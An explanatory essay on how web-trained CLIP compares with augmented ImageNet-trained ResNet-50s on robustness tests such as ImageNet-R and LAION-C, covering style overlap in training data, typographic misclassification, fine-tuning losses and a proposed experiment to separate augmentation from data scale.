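CLIP's training on drawings is an advantage for a developer who needs to classify them. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP classified 60.5% of images correctly, compared with about 47% for an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix. The choice is less clear if most of the images are ordinary photographs, because CLIP without further training is less accurate on those than an ImageNet-trained model. Text in an image can also cause CLIP to misclassify it. When Wang and colleagues printed the name of a wrong category on ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 fell to 22.6%, while the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 68.7%.

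The same ImageNet-R scores don't show whether augmentation or more data better prepares a network for a new style, because drawings are new to only one of the two networks. In the 2024 retraining experiment, training on a set without renditions lowered accuracy on the standard, uncleaned rendition tests from 40.7% to 22.0%. If CLIP's ResNet-50 lost the same proportion, it would score about 33% on ImageNet-R, slightly below the ordinary ImageNet network and well below the augmented one. This is a rough estimate, since the experiment used a different network and training set, but it shows that removing the style overlap could reverse the ranking.

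ImageNet has little of this overlap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that about 1% of its training images are renditions. They also trained ResNet-50 networks on only ImageNet's natural images and found no significant difference in accuracy on any test. Renditions in ImageNet therefore do not explain the gains from AugMix and DeepAugment on ImageNet-R. Training on photographs repainted in artistic styles, however, deliberately introduces a style that resembles some of the paintings in ImageNet-R.

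LAION-C is a fairer test for web-trained networks, but not necessarily for networks trained with augmentation. Its stickers resemble the patches that CutMix pastes into training images, and its shapes hide parts of the object much as random erasing does. Li and colleagues suggest that EVA did well on hidden objects because its training involved filling in missing parts. A developer who compares augmentation methods on LAION-C therefore needs to measure how closely the training edits resemble each test distortion, as Mintun and colleagues did for ImageNet-C.

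Differences in network design and training recipe further complicate the comparison. On LAION-C, the base transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat the one pretrained on 2 billion LAION images by almost 11 points, although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was nearly identical. The ImageNet-21K model divides images into smaller patches and used a different training recipe, so the result does not prove that ImageNet-21K is the better source. But it does show that a network trained on more images is not always more accurate on unfamiliar distortions.

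Fine-tuning can also remove part of the benefit of web data. When CLIP's developers fitted a new final layer to ImageNet, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tested CLIP on 33 datasets and found that fine-tuning on ImageNet made it worse on those least like ImageNet. A comparison should therefore use the web-trained network in the form the developer will deploy.

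Researchers could separate the effect of augmentation from that of scale by training one network design on small and large sets of photographs, with and without augmentation, and testing all four versions on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have released their set of 57 million natural images, which is large enough for this experiment.
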